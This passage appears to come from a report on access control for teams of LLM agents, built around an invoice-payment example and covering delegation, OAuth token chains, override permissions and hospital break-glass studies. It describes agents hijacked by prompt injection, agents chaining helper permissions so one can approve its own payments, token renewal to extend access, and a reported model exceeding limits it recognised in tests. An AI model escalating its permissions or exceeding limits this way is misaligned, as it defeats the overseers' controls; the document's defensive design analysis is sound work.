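All four schemes either allow or deny a request. In *A Vision for Access Control in LLM-based Agent Systems*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2025) argue that this binary choice is too crude for agents that handle text, and that permissions should govern the flow of information.

In one example, a senior manager, Alice, and a junior analyst, Bob, each ask an agent to summarize a confidential quarterly financial report. Alice gets a detailed summary with financial figures and client information. Bob isn't entitled to all of this, but his reason for asking is legitimate, so the agent gives him an overview that leaves out the sensitive figures, masks the clients' names and reduces the company's strategy to a vague phrase about "exploring new markets".

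To produce such answers, the proposed system would consider the asker's identity and relationships, the setting, the purpose of the request, and the relevant laws and norms. A separate "reasoning engine" would make the decision, because the model doing the work is vulnerable to prompt injection. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's opening claim that access control should be an "intrinsic cognitive capability" of the agent. The separate engine is easier to defend because of the prompt injection risk that Li and colleagues describe.

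Labels and fixed rules can control the flow of information without a model's judgment, as in Fides and in Bell and La Padula's rules from the 1970s. But deciding how much Bob may learn and rewriting the report accordingly require judgment. Li and colleagues are right that fixed labels handle implied meaning badly. For example, a summary might contain no forbidden figure and still reveal that the company is about to lose its largest client.

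The objection is that a model's decisions are harder to predict and audit than fixed roles. An auditor can check whether Bob's role included the report, but people can disagree about whether "exploring new markets" told him too much, and the agent might choose a more revealing phrase tomorrow. In Jing's tests, models often changed their verdict when they judged the same case again. Silverlock adds that when a model judges someone's intent from text, an attacker can use that text to influence the judgment. He prefers to give the agent less power, so that there is less to judge.

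Li and colleagues accept part of this objection. They describe relying solely on a language model as opaque and unreliable, and propose a hybrid in which a model interprets the context and formal logic applies the access rules. They expect a separate engine to be easier to audit, but it may be slower and may lack some of the context available to the main model. The hybrid would apply rules predictably, but it would still depend on the model's interpretation. If a deceptive message led the model to conclude that Bob was preparing a board meeting, the logic could apply the wrong rule even if it worked as designed. The position paper reports no experiments, and it also calls for new policy languages and better tests.

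The proposal is also mainly about reading, where a partial answer can still be useful to Bob. For writing, gating and overriding, the company still needs a definite yes or no, since changing only part of a bank account number, for example, is no use to anyone. A model could reasonably decide how much detail to give the Planner about a supplier, as long as fixed rules have already excluded everything the Planner may not see.

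### Can an agent's stated purpose be trusted?

*Purpose-based* permission depends on why a party wants access. The company might let the Researcher read a supplier's bank details to correct them, but not to answer a question from another supplier. Privacy rules often work this way. NIST's catalogue of security and privacy controls includes one on the purposes for which an organization processes personal information.

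An agent that wants access may be the one stating the purpose, and a hijacked Researcher could state "correcting bank details" as easily as an honest one. Booth and colleagues ask how an agent might convey the intent of its actions, but leave the question open. *OWASP ASI03*, a guide from the security vendor PointGuard AI, recommends "signed intent envelopes", which attach a signed statement of purpose to a request. As with a signed approval, the signature shows who made the statement but not that it is true.

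A more reliable approach is to take the purpose from whoever starts the task. Silverlock's design fixes the task's scope before the agent begins reading, and the agent can't change it. The company can then compare the agent's behavior with the purpose. For example, if a run to correct one supplier's details opens 300 supplier records, the company can tell that something has gone wrong. ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend flagging differences between stated intentions and observed behavior, and checking an agent's current goals against the approved ones.

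This comparison misses misuse that looks like normal work. The Planner might properly read a confidential price to pay an invoice, then mention it in a message to another supplier. Its purpose was genuine when it read the price, so only a control on where the information goes next would catch the leak.

### What official and professional bodies advise

The most established advice is in NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020, last revised August 2025). Control AC-6 requires least privilege. Its text, as reproduced in STIG Viewer's *NIST 800-53 Rev 5*, covers both users and "processes acting on behalf of users", so it applies to agents as written. Under AC-6, organizations should also consider creating more roles and accounts where least privilege requires them.

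NIST's control AC-5, on separation of duty, requires an organization to identify the duties it needs to separate and set access permissions to match. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 AC-5* reproduces NIST's explanation, which recommends that the people who administer access control not also administer audits. In the invoice company, whoever edits the matrix should not manage the log. NIST presents the control as a way to reduce abuse by people acting without collusion, so it offers less protection if two agents collude.

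NIST's 2026 concept paper is specifically about agents but consists mostly of questions, including whether permissions can change as an agent's context changes and how to tie an approval to a particular human. NIST received over 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026). One included a request for a way to authorize an agent for specific tasks without exposing the user's main credentials, as described in the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Cybersecurity Better Identity Coalitions Submit Comments to NIST on Agentic AI*. By November 2026, NIST had released a summary of the responses and was still inviting comments, according to its *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*.

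In December 2025, OWASP, a community that publishes security guidance, released a list of the ten main risks for agentic applications (OWASP, 2025). Two of them directly concern permissions. In ASI02, an agent uses a permitted tool in an unsafe way. Akto's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications 2026* lists remedies including making access decisions independently of the agent's reasoning and requiring extra approval for destructive actions. In ASI03, agents inherit or pass on more privilege than they should. Aikido's *OWASP Top 10 Agentic Applications* lists short-lived credentials, permissions for each task and a check on every action as remedies. Akto and Aikido both sell security products.

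The six-agency guidance is the broadest. It warns about fixed roles but still recommends role-based identity management, along with expiring credentials and temporary permissions for parts of a task. Roles and temporary permissions are compatible if the role limits what an agent can be granted. Moderately risky actions should need approval from several agents, and high-stakes actions should also need a human's approval. System designers or operators, not the agents, should decide which actions need human approval. Agents should not be able to change their own privileges or write to the logs.

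The table shows which of the four permissions each provision addresses:

| Source | Read and write | Gate | Override |
|---|---|---|---|
| AC-6 | only what assigned tasks need | – | – |
| AC-5 | divided among parties | indirectly, by separating duties | – |
| Booth and colleagues | questions about setting and changing them | questions about human approval | – |
| ASI02 and ASI03 | limited to the task, checked on every action | extra approval for high-impact actions | – |
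| ASD's ACSC and partners | limited to the task, with expiry | approval by agents, humans or both | humans can interrupt tasks; agents cannot override safety constraints |

Override permissions get the least attention. Even the six agencies don't specify which humans should be able to interrupt a task, or whether one agent may set aside another's decision. An organization that followed all of this advice would still have to fill in the override part of its matrix itself.

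The agencies also advise using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. A team of agents that pays suppliers would be hard to fit within that limit, however well the company designed its permissions.

Most of this advice assumes that one organization controls all the agents. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, distinguishes that arrangement from shared environments, where several organizations agree on rules, and from open ones with no central authority. NIST's proposed project excludes agents from untrusted outside sources, at least initially. If the paper supplier's own agent sent the new account number, the invoice company could limit what that agent may submit, but it couldn't assign the agent's role within the supplier's business or inspect how the supplier controls it. It would be safest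 to treat the message like any other email and confirm the number by phone.

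## Can an agent gain permissions that the matrix does not show?

An access matrix shows what each agent may do at one moment. If the company's rules let agents create helpers or pass on permissions, the matrix can change while the agents work, and an agent may end up with a permission nobody meant it to have.

Suppose the invoice company lets the Planner create helper agents on busy days (an illustration). Any agent may pass a permission it holds to a helper it owns, and the Checker may lend its gate to any helper when requests pile up. Three steps then cause trouble:

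1. The Planner creates a Helper. The matrix gains a row and a column for it, and the Planner becomes its owner.
2. The Planner passes the Helper its permission to write payment requests.
3. The Checker lends the Helper its gate on payment requests.

The rules permit every step, but the Helper can now approve its own requests, which no agent could do before. An auditor who read the matrix that morning would have found nothing wrong, because the Helper didn't exist yet. To find the problem in advance, the auditor would also have needed to read the rules for changing the matrix.

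### A model of a changing matrix

In *Protection in Operating Systems* (1976), Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman stated this problem mathematically. Their model consists of an access matrix and a finite list of commands that change it. Each command tests whether certain permissions are present in certain cells and, if they all are, performs a fixed series of operations. The six kinds of operation are entering or deleting a permission, creating or destroying a party, and creating or destroying an object.

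The rule behind step 2 would be a command like this:

pass_write(*giver*, *helper*, *thing*): if "own" is in (*giver*, *helper*) and "write" is in (*giver*, *thing*), enter "write" into (*helper*, *thing*)

Commands in this model contain no loops. They also cannot test whether a permission is absent, so the Checker's rule could not include the exception "unless the helper can write requests". The model does not fix the order of commands, because nobody knows in advance which agent will act first.

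A command *leaks* a permission if it enters that permission into a cell that lacked it. This counts as a leak even if the command immediately deletes the permission, because a party could use it in between. A starting matrix is *safe* for a permission if no sequence of commands, however long, can leak that permission. Leaks are not necessarily harmful, because any useful system lets some parties grant permissions. Harrison and colleagues therefore recommend removing the parties trusted with a permission, such as the duty officers in the invoice company, before asking whether it can leak.

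The company's more specific question is whether one agent can ever both write and approve payment requests. It can ask this by adding an imaginary command that enters an invented permission, "both", into any cell that contains "write" and "gate". If "both" can leak, some agent can approve its own requests. The 1976 paper uses a similar technique for questions about one particular object.

### Why no general test exists

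Harrison and colleagues proved that no algorithm can decide, for every list of commands and every starting matrix, whether a permission can leak. Their proof uses the matrix to simulate a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape by following a finite table of instructions. Mathematicians already knew that no algorithm can tell, for every Turing machine, whether it will ever reach its final state.

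The proof translates the machine into a matrix and commands:

- Each cell of the tape becomes a party. Each party owns the next one, which keeps the cells in order.
- The symbol in a cell becomes a permission that the party has over itself.
- The machine's current state becomes another permission, which the party at the machine's current position has over itself.
- Each instruction becomes one or two commands that check for the current state and symbol and replace them. If the machine moves past the last cell it has used, the command creates a new party.

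The permission that represents the final state appears in the matrix only if the machine reaches that state. An algorithm that could always predict leaks could therefore also predict whether any given Turing machine will reach its final state, which no algorithm can do. The same limit can apply even to a single list of commands, if those commands simulate a machine that can run any program.

The theorem doesn't prevent anyone from proving that a particular system is safe. Harrison and colleagues compare the situation to grammar. No algorithm can detect ambiguity in every grammar of a common type, but people can still prove that the grammar of a given programming language is unambiguous. Algorithms also exist for some restricted kinds of system:

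| Restriction on the commands | Can an algorithm always decide? |
|---|---|
| None | no |
| Each command performs only one operation | yes |
| No command creates anything | yes, but probably in exponential time |
| No command deletes or destroys anything | no |
| No command deletes or destroys anything, and each tests only one condition | yes |

The last two rows come from *ECS 235B, Foundations of Information and Computer Security* (2014), a set of university course slides. The one-operation case is too narrow for the invoice team, because creating a Helper and becoming its owner takes two operations. Tripunitara and Li found and corrected an error in the original argument about how much computation this case needs (*The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*).

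Franco and Gershenson (2026) present a similar result about the behavior of AI agents in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*. They argue that no algorithm can predict whether an agent will run a program equivalent to a given dangerous one, and that agents that are safe alone can be unsafe together. But their result concerns what an agent will do, which depends on a language model. Whether an agent can gain a permission depends only on the matrix and the commands, which engineers can simplify until an algorithm can answer the question.

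### Take-grant: a system that is easy to check

Lipton and Snyder (1977), in *A linear time algorithm for deciding subject security*, studied a system with a small, fixed set of rules. This *take-grant* model represents permissions as labeled arrows between parties and objects. It has four rules:

- Take: if A has "take" over B, A may copy any permission B has.
- Grant: if A has "grant" over B, A may give B any permission A has.
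- Create: A may create a new party or object and have any permissions over it.
- Remove: A may give up permissions it has.

Under these rules, an algorithm can decide in time proportional to the size of the graph whether a permission can reach a given party, even if the parties can create any number of new parties. When every party is able to act, a permission can spread from one party to another if a path of "take" and "grant" arrows connects them, whichever way the arrows point.

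The direction of the arrows doesn't matter because parties can cooperate. Suppose the Planner and the Checker each have "grant" over the Helper, and the Checker has given its gate to the Helper. The Planner can get the gate even though it has no "take" over the Helper. It creates a second helper, keeps both "take" and "grant" over it, and gives the first Helper "grant" over it. The first Helper then gives the gate to the second, and the Planner takes it from there. The Planner can now approve its own requests without using the Helper.

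The test assumes that every agent along the path cooperates, so it describes the worst case. This is sensible for AI agents, since an injected instruction might lead each of them to pass a permission on. The model's simple rules make it fast to check but limit what it can express. For example, "take" and "grant" apply to every permission alike, so a company can't make an exception for the Checker's gate.

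### Passing on only part of one's permissions

Passing permissions to another party is called *delegation*. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) proposes rules for delegation among AI agents but doesn't test them in a working system. Under these rules, an agent that hands over part of its task should pass on only the strict subset of its permissions that this part needs. An attacker who hijacks the second agent then gains fewer permissions than the first agent has.

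This rule alone would not have prevented the problem in the invoice team. The Planner passed on one of its permissions and the Checker passed on one of its own, so both could follow the rule and still give the Helper a dangerous combination. The company also needs to ensure that a helper receives permissions only from the agent that created it, and that no helper passes permissions back. For a helper *h* of the Planner and a further helper *k* that *h* creates, this gives

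permissions(*k*) ⊆ permissions(*h*) ⊆ permissions(Planner).

An auditor could then read the Planner's row to find the limit for the Planner's helpers and all of their helpers. The limit applies only to permissions, so a helper could still make the Checker a confused deputy by sending it a misleading message.

The subset has to be a definite list of permissions, because a task description in ordinary language can be ambiguous. *SentinelAgent* (2026), a design for government agents, gives the example "Assess applicant records for potential program ineligibility", which fits both a legitimate review and a malicious one. It also claims to prove that no fixed algorithm can classify every such description correctly. The proof applies a theorem about computer programs to ordinary language by loose analogy, so the ambiguous examples are better evidence.

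South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, suggest having a language model translate people's ordinary-language instructions into formal rules. For example, a user might allow an agent to work in one project's folders but not in any financial folders. The model lists the folders, which the user corrects and approves before the list takes effect. South, Marro and colleagues leave testing the reliability of these translations to future work. They also warn that people who receive too many approval requests may start granting them without reading them.

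### Permission to grant permissions

An agent may need a permission without needing the power to pass it on. Lampson's copy flag separated the two in 1971. Tomašev and colleagues propose *meta-permissions*, which control what an agent may grant to others, because an agent can be good at a task but bad at judging whether another agent is capable or trustworthy enough to do it. Such an agent might have to ask an outside verifier to approve the transfer.

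In the invoice team, the Planner could have permission to pass on "read" for shared memory but not "write" for payment requests. Step 2 would then fail. If the Checker couldn't pass on its gate, step 3 would fail too.

Somebody also has to decide who may grant meta-permissions. In *Security Analysis in Role-Based Access Control*, Li and Tripunitara note that delegating role administration makes a system more flexible but may reduce an organization's control over its resources. They propose analyzing the rules to check that the properties the organization cares about will still hold after the delegation.

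Agent software does not always support such distinctions. Tomašev and colleagues found that the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, gives a caller full use of a tool and has no built-in way to narrow that access. They suggest adding *delegation capability tokens*. Such a token might give read-only access to one folder on a file server. Each agent in a chain could add further restrictions before passing the token on.

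### Keeping track of the original principal

A helper's authority ultimately comes from a person or organization (the *principal*). If a log records only the helper, nobody can tell whose authority the helper used. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) reports that agents often impersonate their users in ways that outside services cannot detect.

South and colleagues propose replacing this impersonation with three linked tokens. One identifies the user and another identifies the agent. The user signs the third, a delegation token that refers to the other two. It describes what the agent may do, and either when the permission expires or where a service can check whether the user has revoked it. A service that receives the delegation token can verify all three before granting access.

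Their design extends OAuth, a widely used protocol that lets one online service use a person's data at another. For example, a calendar service can use it to read someone's flight details from an airline. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, an extension by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, specifies how a program can exchange one token for another. In the invoice team, the Helper would send the authorization server, which issues tokens, one token identifying the principal and another identifying the Helper. The server would check both and could issue a new token that names both parties. If the Helper sent only the principal's token, it would get an impersonation token, and services would treat the Helper as the principal.

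The extension covers most of what a token needs to record, but not everything:

| What the token should record | What OAuth token exchange supplies |
|---|---|
| Whose authority the agent is using | a field called "sub" |
| Which agent is acting now | a field called "act" |
| Which agents acted earlier in the chain | further "act" fields inside the first, for information only |
| What the agent may do, where and until when | fields for scope, intended recipient and expiry |
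| Who may act on the principal's behalf | a field called "may_act" |
| Which earlier token it came from, so that revocation can spread | no general method |

Under the standard, earlier agents are "for information only", so a service must ignore them when it decides whether to allow a request. A system like SEAgent would refuse a request if an untrusted agent appeared earlier in the chain, but the payment tool couldn't refuse it for that reason. The company would have to account for the untrusted agent when it issues the token, for example by narrowing the token's scope.

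Later proposals try to make the chain more dependable. *AI Identity* (2026) points out that OAuth assumes a person is present to give consent and that permission is then handed over only once. It adds that no widely deployed token format carries a cryptographically verifiable chain of delegation. In *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) propose six formats for the chain. Some disclose only part of it, which could suit a company that doesn't want a supplier to see all its internal agents. McGuinness (2026) notes that existing specifications represent delegated agents inconsistently. His *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* proposes separate fields for the principal, the acting agent and the registered software. Both proposals are still drafts.

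Even a complete chain doesn't determine who is responsible. Tomašev and colleagues think it may be unreasonable to expect a person to check on a helper many steps away. They propose points in the chain at which an agent must either accept full liability for everything that happens further down or stop and ask the person for new authority.

### Expiry and revocation down the chain

If the company revokes the Planner's permissions, it will usually also want to revoke any permissions the Planner passed on. Tomašev and colleagues recommend doing this automatically when an agent behaves suspiciously or its reputation score suddenly drops. Every token derived from the agent's permissions would then stop working.

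OAuth token exchange does not guarantee that revoking the old token also revokes the new one. Jones and colleagues explain that an exchange creates no close link between the two tokens, and that whether a revocation carries over depends on how each organization builds its system. The Helper's token might keep working after the company has revoked the Planner's.

Short-lived tokens reduce the problem, and one of the standard's examples uses a token that lasts only a minute. But an agent may be able to exchange a token for a new one just before it expires. If each token lasts ten minutes and the Helper exchanges its token after nine, it gets 19 minutes of access in total, and it could keep repeating the exchange. The server should never give a new token a later expiry time than the token it came from.

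### Rules that keep the question answerable

Fixed roles make the company's question much easier to answer. If all the Planner's helpers have the same role, one row can represent them all, however many the Planner creates. An auditor can then apply every command repeatedly, ignoring deletions, until no command adds anything new. Ignoring deletions never blocks a command, because commands in the 1976 model test only for permissions that are present.

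For the invoice team, the table would have six rows, for the five agents and the helper role, and 11 columns, for those six and the five protected things. With six kinds of permission (read, write, gate, override, own and permission to create helpers), there are 6 × 11 × 6 = 396 possible entries, so the procedure ends after at most 396 additions. If "write" and "gate" on payment requests never appear together in one agent's cell, no permitted sequence of steps can combine them. The procedure may give false alarms, because an agent might lose one permission before it gains the other.

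Each restriction that makes the matrix easier to check also makes the team less flexible:

| Design choice | What it prevents | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Helpers have a fixed role | new combinations of permissions | some helpers have more permissions than their task needs, and others too few |
| No agent can add to its own permissions, directly or through a helper | agents promoting themselves | an agent that needs something new has to wait for an administrator |
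| Each helper receives permissions from only one agent | one helper combining two agents' powers | work that needs both agents' permissions takes two helpers |
| Helpers can't create more helpers | long chains that are hard to trace | helpers can't divide large jobs further |
| A helper's permissions end when its parent's do | access that outlasts its source | long tasks may stop halfway, and services must check for revocation |

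A ban on agents expanding their own permissions has to cover their helpers too. Otherwise, the Planner could give a helper the power to grant permissions and have the helper grant more to the Planner.

The invoice company could accept most of these drawbacks. Its helpers could have a fixed role that lets them only read supplier records and report to the Planner, and the Checker could avoid delegating its gate permission. If payment requests piled up, an administrator could start a second Checker with the same role as the first. Some payments would be late when no administrator was available, but no agent could approve a request it had written.

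## What does permission to override allow, and which kinds are there?

When payment requests pile up and no administrator is available, somebody at the invoice company may want to release an urgent payment without the Checker's approval. Under the company's matrix, nobody may do this, and the duty officer may only stop payments. Stopping and releasing are both overrides, and a company has to decide separately who may do each.

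Permission to override lets one party set a decision aside or decide where another normally would. A party with a gate makes decisions in the ordinary course of work, as the Checker does every day, but an override may go unused for months. In *Extending Access Control Models with Break-glass*, Brucker and Petritsch (2009) warn that people rarely use the procedures for exceptional cases and so haven't tested them well.

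### Six kinds of override

The invoice company could grant six kinds (an illustration):

| Kind | Example | Harm from wrong use | Harm from failing to use it | Can the company undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop an action | The officer stops a payment that the Checker approved | An honest supplier waits for its money | A fraudster receives the money | Usually, by paying later |
| Let through a refused action | The officer releases a payment that the Checker refused | A fraudster receives the money | An honest supplier waits for its money | Only if the bank can recover the money |
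| Reverse a completed action | The officer restores a supplier's old account number | A correct number disappears | Later payments go to the wrong account | Yes, if the store keeps both numbers |
| Act in another's place | The officer writes a payment request while the Planner is out of service | One party may control two steps that the company meant to separate | Payments stop until engineers repair the Planner | Depends on the action |
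| Change the rules | Two officers raise the €10,000 cap | Every later payment has weaker protection | A bad rule keeps causing errors | The rule, yes; payments made under it, often not |
| Reassign permissions | An administrator moves the payment tool from a hijacked Payer to a new one | The wrong agent gains the tool | The hijacked Payer keeps its access | Yes, if an honest party can still edit the matrix |

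Reversing an action is easy only if somebody has prepared for it. *Enforcing Well-formed and Partially-formed Transactions for Unix* (Povey, 1999) describes a system built around such preparation. It distinguishes legitimate actions, which the rules allow, from dangerous ones, which they forbid, and between these it places questionable actions, which may be reasonable but need privileges the user doesn't normally have. In Povey's example, an employee with an urgent deadline arrives early, finds that someone has changed the printer's settings, and can't reach the administrator.

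Povey's "optimistic" approach lets the employee fix the printer and has the administrator judge the repair afterwards. The system runs a procedure this way only if someone has certified a matching procedure that returns the data to a valid state. It also logs everything needed for the reversal, and users can add to the log but not edit it. An administrator may later decide that the reversal was the mistake, so a designer has to choose whether people can undo reversals too.

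Povey considered this approach suitable for urgent, collaborative work such as health care, but not for finance, where the risk of fraud outweighs the benefit. At the invoice company, it suits some actions but not others. The company can restore a supplier record within seconds, but that won't bring back money the Payer has already sent to a false account.

A business sometimes needs one person to act in another's place to keep running. Schefer-Wenzl and Strembeck (2014) describe critical tasks that someone without the usual authorization has to perform in an emergency. A company can also arrange a substitute in advance. Ferreira and Lenzini, in *Comparing and Integrating Break-the-Glass and Delegation in Role-based Access Control for Healthcare*, distinguish overriding a refusal in an emergency from temporary delegation, for example to a substitute doctor. In either case, the log should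 name the officer as the author of the payment request, and the Checker should still examine the request.

Changing the rules and reassigning permissions affect future decisions. An agent that is allowed to reassign permissions can also give itself the other kinds of override, which is a large part of the argument against giving one agent full override.

### Is the right to stop safer to give out?

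A common view is that a company can give out the right to stop much more freely than the right to permit. For most payments, the arithmetic supports this. Let *q* be the probability that a payment is fraudulent, *L* the loss if it goes through, and *D* the cost of delaying an honest payment. Stopping the payment is better on average if

*q* × *L* > (1 − *q*) × *D*.

Suppose fraud would cost the company the whole €4,200, while a delay would cost it a €50 late fee. Stopping the payment is then worthwhile if the chance of fraud is above about 1.2%. Even a weak suspicion justifies a stop, so the company could reasonably let every agent stop the payment on that basis.

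But if the supplier would cancel a delivery, costing the company €20,000 in production, the chance of fraud would have to exceed 83%. Delay can do far more harm in a hospital. *Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems* (2009), a doctoral thesis, puts the availability of information ahead of privacy in a crisis. *Dynamic, Flexible, and Optimistic Access Control* (Peisert and Bishop, 2010) compares too little access to a denial of service, an attack that makes a system unusable for the people who need it.

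A stop can also do harm if it comes at the wrong time or stops the wrong agent. If the officer halts the Payer after the bank has accepted a payment but before the Payer has recorded it, the invoice still looks unpaid, and a later run may pay it again. Stopping a safeguard can have the same effect as permitting the action it guards against. Suppose the company adds an agent that looks for duplicate invoices and objects when it finds one. If another agent stops it, the duplicates go through. Stopping the Checker would be less dangerous, because the payment tool waits for the Checker's approval.

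Payments are also more likely to be stopped wrongly when more parties can stop them. If each agent wrongly stopped 1% of payments, independently of the others, five agents would stop about 5% and 20 agents about 18%. An attacker who hijacked any one of them could block every payment. People also tend to find ways round controls that get in their way. Schneier's *Laissez-Faire Access Control* quotes a paper arguing that users who can't reliably share files will find other ways to do it, usually with less confidentiality and poorer records.

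The common view therefore holds only for a stop that applies to one payment, leaves the records consistent and the safeguards working, and is soon reviewed by a human. The company also needs a way to resume the payment. If the officer could lift a stop, they would have some power to let payments through. Under the matrix, the Planner must instead write a new request and the Checker must approve it, which is slower but keeps the gate in place.

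### Which decision wins when two parties disagree

Suppose the Checker approves the €4,200 payment and the duty officer objects. The monitor needs a rule for turning the two verdicts into one. The best-known set of such rules, called *combining algorithms*, is in the OASIS consortium's *eXtensible Access Control Markup Language (XACML) Version 3.0 Plus Errata 01* (2017), a standard language for writing access policies.

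Under *deny-overrides*, a refusal beats an approval, and Axiomatics' *Combining algorithm*, from a vendor of authorization software, notes that one refusal is enough to beat several approvals. Under *permit-overrides*, an approval beats a refusal. If the officer could return either verdict, the two algorithms would treat the payment as follows:

| Checker | Duty officer | Deny-overrides | Permit-overrides |
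|---|---|---|---|
| permit | deny | refused | paid |
| deny | permit | refused | paid |
| permit | no verdict | paid | paid |
| no verdict | no verdict | undecided | undecided |

People often don't say which rule wins when two conflict. webfarmr.eu's *What is a XACML combining algorithm?* gives the example of Alice, a purchasing manager in Vermont who tries to approve a transaction in Alabama. One rule lets purchasing managers approve transactions, and another forbids anyone to approve a transaction outside their own region. A human reader assumes that the restriction wins, but someone has to specify this for a computer.

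Neither algorithm takes account of who gave the verdict. Under deny-overrides, either the Checker or the officer can stop a payment, and neither can release one that the other has refused. Permit-overrides lets either of them release a payment that the other has refused, so neither can stop one that the other has approved. In the third row, the payment goes ahead under both algorithms even though the officer has said nothing. To require the officer's consent for large payments, the company has to write a rule that refuses them without it. In the last row, the payment tool should refuse by default.

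If the company wants the officer to be able to correct the Checker but not exceed the €10,000 cap, it can combine verdicts in two stages, because XACML lets one set of policies contain another. Ramli, Nielson and Nielson give an example with policies for a national health system, a hospital and a patient. In the invoice company, an inner set would combine the verdicts of the Checker and the officer by permit-overrides. An outer set would then combine that result with the cap by deny-overrides. The officer could release a €4,200 payment that the Checker had wrongly refused, but not one for €12,000.

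### Break-glass access in hospitals

Hospitals have long let people override access refusals, a practice they call *break-glass*, after fire alarms with a glass cover that has to be broken. Brucker and Petritsch describe the traditional method, in which administrators prepare emergency accounts with broad permissions and store the details on, for example, a smart card or paper in a glass cabinet. The administrators monitor any use of the accounts and clean up afterwards. Businesses use similar tools, such as Virsa Firefighter for SAP business software.

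In *How to break access control in a controlled manner* (2006), Ferreira, Cruz-Correia and colleagues describe a procedure they built into the patient records system at Hospital S. João in Porto, Portugal. More than 500 doctors used the system daily. Previously, someone in an emergency could walk into the medical records room and read anything there, and risked punishment only if a witness became suspicious.

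The electronic procedure starts when the system refuses a request. It displays a message that access is still possible but that everything will be recorded. The screen then freezes until the user declines or goes ahead and chooses a reason. If the user goes ahead, the system alerts the responsible superior, and the hospital can later examine whether the access was justified. To send the alert to the right person, the hospital needs an up-to-date record of who supervises whom, which is hard to maintain when staff often change departments. When Ferreira and colleagues wrote, the hospital had not yet fully introduced the procedure.

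Their steps don't include a time limit. Brucker and Petritsch provide for one indirectly, through *emergency levels* that authorized people can switch on and off. Each level is a policy that allows everything the regular policy allows and something more. If *A*(*p*) is the set of actions that the regular policy *p* allows, then for every emergency level *e*

*A*(*p*) ⊂ *A*(*e*).

A request counts as an override if the regular policy refuses it and a level that is switched on allows it. If several levels allow it, the system uses the one closest to the regular policy. Each level can have its own obligations, such as more detailed logging. A separate policy sets who may switch levels on and off, so a person who benefits from a level need not be the one who switches it on.

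This design is more precise than an emergency account because it extends individual permissions. In Brucker and Petritsch's example, only the owner of a medical record may normally update or delete it. In an emergency, every user may read any record, for instance to check a patient's medication, but still may not change it. However, a level can only add permissions, so this model can't represent a stop.

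### How exceptional access became routine

*A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems* (Rostad and Edsberg, 2006) examined access logs from a hospital where staff used exceptional access so often, and in so many parts of the hospital, that it was no longer exceptional. Checking the log for misuse was not feasible, partly because the log was so large and partly because many of the recorded reasons were ready-made or uninformative.

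*Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice* cites a Norwegian study by Rostad and Edsberg in which 12,298 staff, about 45% of users, authorized themselves to open patient records. They opened roughly half of 100,000 records this way. Norwegian guidance, in *Fact sheet 14*, requires a documented reason for every such access and treats each one as an irregularity that somebody must follow up, which would be very hard at this scale. A simulation in *Access Control in Heterogenous Health Care Systems* found that a large hospital could not review all the log entries for such accesses, and that reviewing even a few percent would be a very large job.

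A hospital in Porto later had a similar experience. Portuguese law limits access to genetic reports to a defined group of health professionals, so the hospital put a break-glass warning in front of the reports. Ferreira, Farinha and colleagues, in *Log Analysis of Human Computer Interactions Regarding Break The Glass Accesses* (2013), counted 5,608 attempts by people outside the group to open a report between May 2009 and December 2012. Those users gave up at the warning in 2,537 cases (45%) and went ahead in the other 3,071. The authorized group opened only 567 reports in the same period, so about 84% of the successful accesses were overrides.

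The reasons in the log were not very informative. Staff chose "urgency" for 40% of the overrides. One person chose it for 134 of 137, and another claimed all 131 times to belong, or deserve to belong, to the authorized group. But when staff wrote their own reason, just over half stated that they were the patient's doctor and had ordered the test. They had a good reason to see the report, and the regular permissions didn't allow for it.

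A high rate of overrides may therefore mean that the permissions are wrong, not that people are misusing overrides. Rostad and Edsberg used the informative reasons in their log as a starting point for better rules. If the invoice company's officer released 50 refused payments a month, the company should first find out why the Checker kept refusing them. Otherwise, a fraudulent payment could easily go unnoticed among the 50.

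### Which safeguards rely on fear of punishment

A break-glass warning leaves the decision to the user and relies on the user caring about the consequences. In Porto, 45% gave up, which suggests that many people do care, but 93% of those who gave up simply closed the browser. Some may have opened the report by mistake or taken the warning for a fault.

*Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees' Unauthorized Access* (Jiang, Culbertson and Bai, 2022) provides better evidence, from a trial of 444 employees at an American medical center who had opened patient records without permission. The center emailed 219 of them the same night to say that it had noticed and that unauthorized access violates privacy. Of those 219, 4 (2%) did it again within the seven-month trial, compared with 90 (40%) of the 225 who received no email. The center disciplined nobody until the trial was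 over. The trial shows that people behave differently once they know someone is watching, but it doesn't separate fear of punishment from embarrassment or from learning the rule. One author works for Protenus, a company that sells software for monitoring access to patient records.

An AI agent has no job or professional license to lose. A model trained on human writing may respond to a warning much as an employee would, but a company can't rely on this. A hijacked agent follows the attacker's text, and GPT-6 Astra's reasoning in the British tests often showed that it had recognized a limit before exceeding it. The company would have to replace whatever depends on the user's conscience or fear:

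| Safeguard | What it relies on in a hospital | What could replace it for an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Staff judge honestly that there is an emergency | The monitor checks a fact, such as a payment deadline within the hour |
| Stated reason | Staff expect to answer for a false one | Evidence the agent can't write itself, such as a matching purchase order |
| Time limit | Software ends the access | The same, with a limit on the number of uses |
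| Alert | Staff worry about what a superior will think, and the superior reads the alert | The action waits until a human answers |
| Later review | Staff fear discipline | An administrator reverses the action, withdraws the permission or corrects the rules |

The time limit carries over to agents almost unchanged because software enforces it. Agents need the limit on the number of uses because they work so quickly that one might break the glass hundreds of times before anyone read the first alert. Ferreira and colleagues already worried in 2006 that managers would receive so many notifications that they would stop checking them.

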